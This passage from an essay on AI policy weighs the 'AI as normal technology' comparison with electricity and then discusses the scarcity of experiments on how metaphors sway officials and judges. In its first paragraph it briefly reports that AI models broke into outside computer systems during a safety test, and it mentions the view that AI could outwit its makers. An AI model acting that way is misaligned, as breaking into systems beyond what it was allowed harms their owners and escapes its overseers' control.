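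The comparison with electricity is less convincing for AI agents because, unlike electric motors, they choose the steps towards a goal. During a safety test, Anthropic's models broke into outside computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such incidents call for better security, which they already recommend. Whether that is enough depends on how capable the systems become and how much freedom their owners give them, and we can't learn either from the history of electricity.

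Speed is another difficulty, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas a software company can give millions of customers a more capable model overnight. Todd's finding that experts underestimated recent progress weakens any case for calm that depends on slow improvement. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about adoption, and organisations may still take years to change how they work.

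"AI as Normal Technology" makes a mostly literal claim that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and that people can keep control of it. Hinton thinks that AI will want things and outwit its makers. A policymaker choosing between these views needs evidence about their predictions, because each side's comparisons follow from what it predicts.

### Tests on officials, judges and researchers

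No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned officials or judges different metaphors for AI and compared their decisions. Field's reading task tested AI researchers, but it compared whole arguments and had too few participants.

The closest test on officials used stories rather than metaphors. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed the offices of thousands of American state legislators about AI policy and randomly varied the message. Both stories and expert information led more recipients to engage with the material than a comparison message did. This shows that researchers can run experiments on politicians at scale, but opening a link about AI doesn't show how a legislator would vote on regulating it.

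Small effects will always be hard to detect in such experiments because there are so few officials. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, fewer than half the number needed to detect the average effect that a metaphorical word had in the political studies. It has roughly 870 federal judgeships with life tenure. If all of those judges took part, half reading one metaphor and half another, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about *d* = 0.19.
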